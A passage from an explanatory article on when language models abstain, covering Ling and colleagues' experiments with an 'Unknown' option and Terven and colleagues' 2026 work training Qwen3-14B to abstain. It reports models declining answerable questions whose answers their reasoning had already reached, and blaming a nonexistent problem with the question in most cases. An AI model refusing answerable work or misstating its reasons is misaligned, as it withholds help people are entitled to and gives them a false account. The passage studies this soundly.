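| True, false, unknown | 59.5% | 6.0% | 34.5% |

When Ling and colleagues took the questions that a model had called unknown and asked them again without that option, the model got about 66% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. They conclude that the extra option caused the abstentions, and that the models were imitating the form of abstention as well as expressing real doubt.

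Some of the evidence for this is strong. In about 41% of cases where a model chose "Unknown", its written reasoning had already reached the correct conclusion. When asked why they abstained, the models cited a problem with the question at least 94.6% of the time, although all the questions were answerable.

Models abstained almost as often when "Unknown" was replaced with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean". This could mean that any third option distracts a model. But in one reply, a model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which suggests that it was unsure and chose the word because no other option let it abstain.

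A rate of 66% does not show that the models could answer the questions reliably. A model that always got a third of them right and had a 50% chance on the rest would do about as well. Whether the models should have answered depends on the penalty for an error. A 66% chance of being right justifies answering if the penalty is 1 point, but not if it is 3. Across all the questions, the extra option removed about 20 right answers and about 15 wrong ones per 100, so it improves the total score if the penalty is more than about 1.4 points. The experiment set no penalty, so the models had no information about which choice was better.

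The effect was also much weaker on four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the models rarely chose "Unknown" and their accuracy changed little. Larger models were less prone to the effect.

### Training a model to abstain

Earlier fine-tuning experiments showed that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. Teaching a model to abstain without losing too many right answers is harder. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using trivia questions and Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model.

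In the first approach, Terven and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward. For a required confidence τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ, and abstaining earned 0. At τ = 0.85, a right answer gained 0.15 points and an error lost 0.85. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above τ, just as with an open rubric. The researchers compared four versions of this training, with three runs each, and found no consistent gain from the changes they tested. They used only 504 training questions, so a larger effort might succeed. They mention gains from TruthRL, an earlier method that also rewards right answers, abstentions and errors differently, but its data and training differed too much for a direct comparison.

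The second approach left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate "selector" to judge its answers. The researchers collected 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, marked each one right or wrong, and trained a copy of the model to predict the mark. The system showed an answer only if the selector's estimate exceeded the required confidence. For comparison, they used the original model's estimate of whether its answer was right, adjusted to match past results.

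| | Model's own estimate | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Answers that were wrong | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | about 16 | about 26 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | about 5 | about 4 |

These figures combine results at required confidences of 65% and 85%. Compared with the model's own estimate, the selector let through about 70% more right answers without letting through more wrong ones, so the estimate had been excluding many answers that were safe to give. The system still declined more than two-thirds of the questions.

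On a second set of questions, from the NQ-Open dataset, the selector again did better than the model's own estimate, but its total score was below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. The selector is also a fitted model, trained and adjusted only on the first set of questions, so its estimates can fail under distribution shift just as the answers can.
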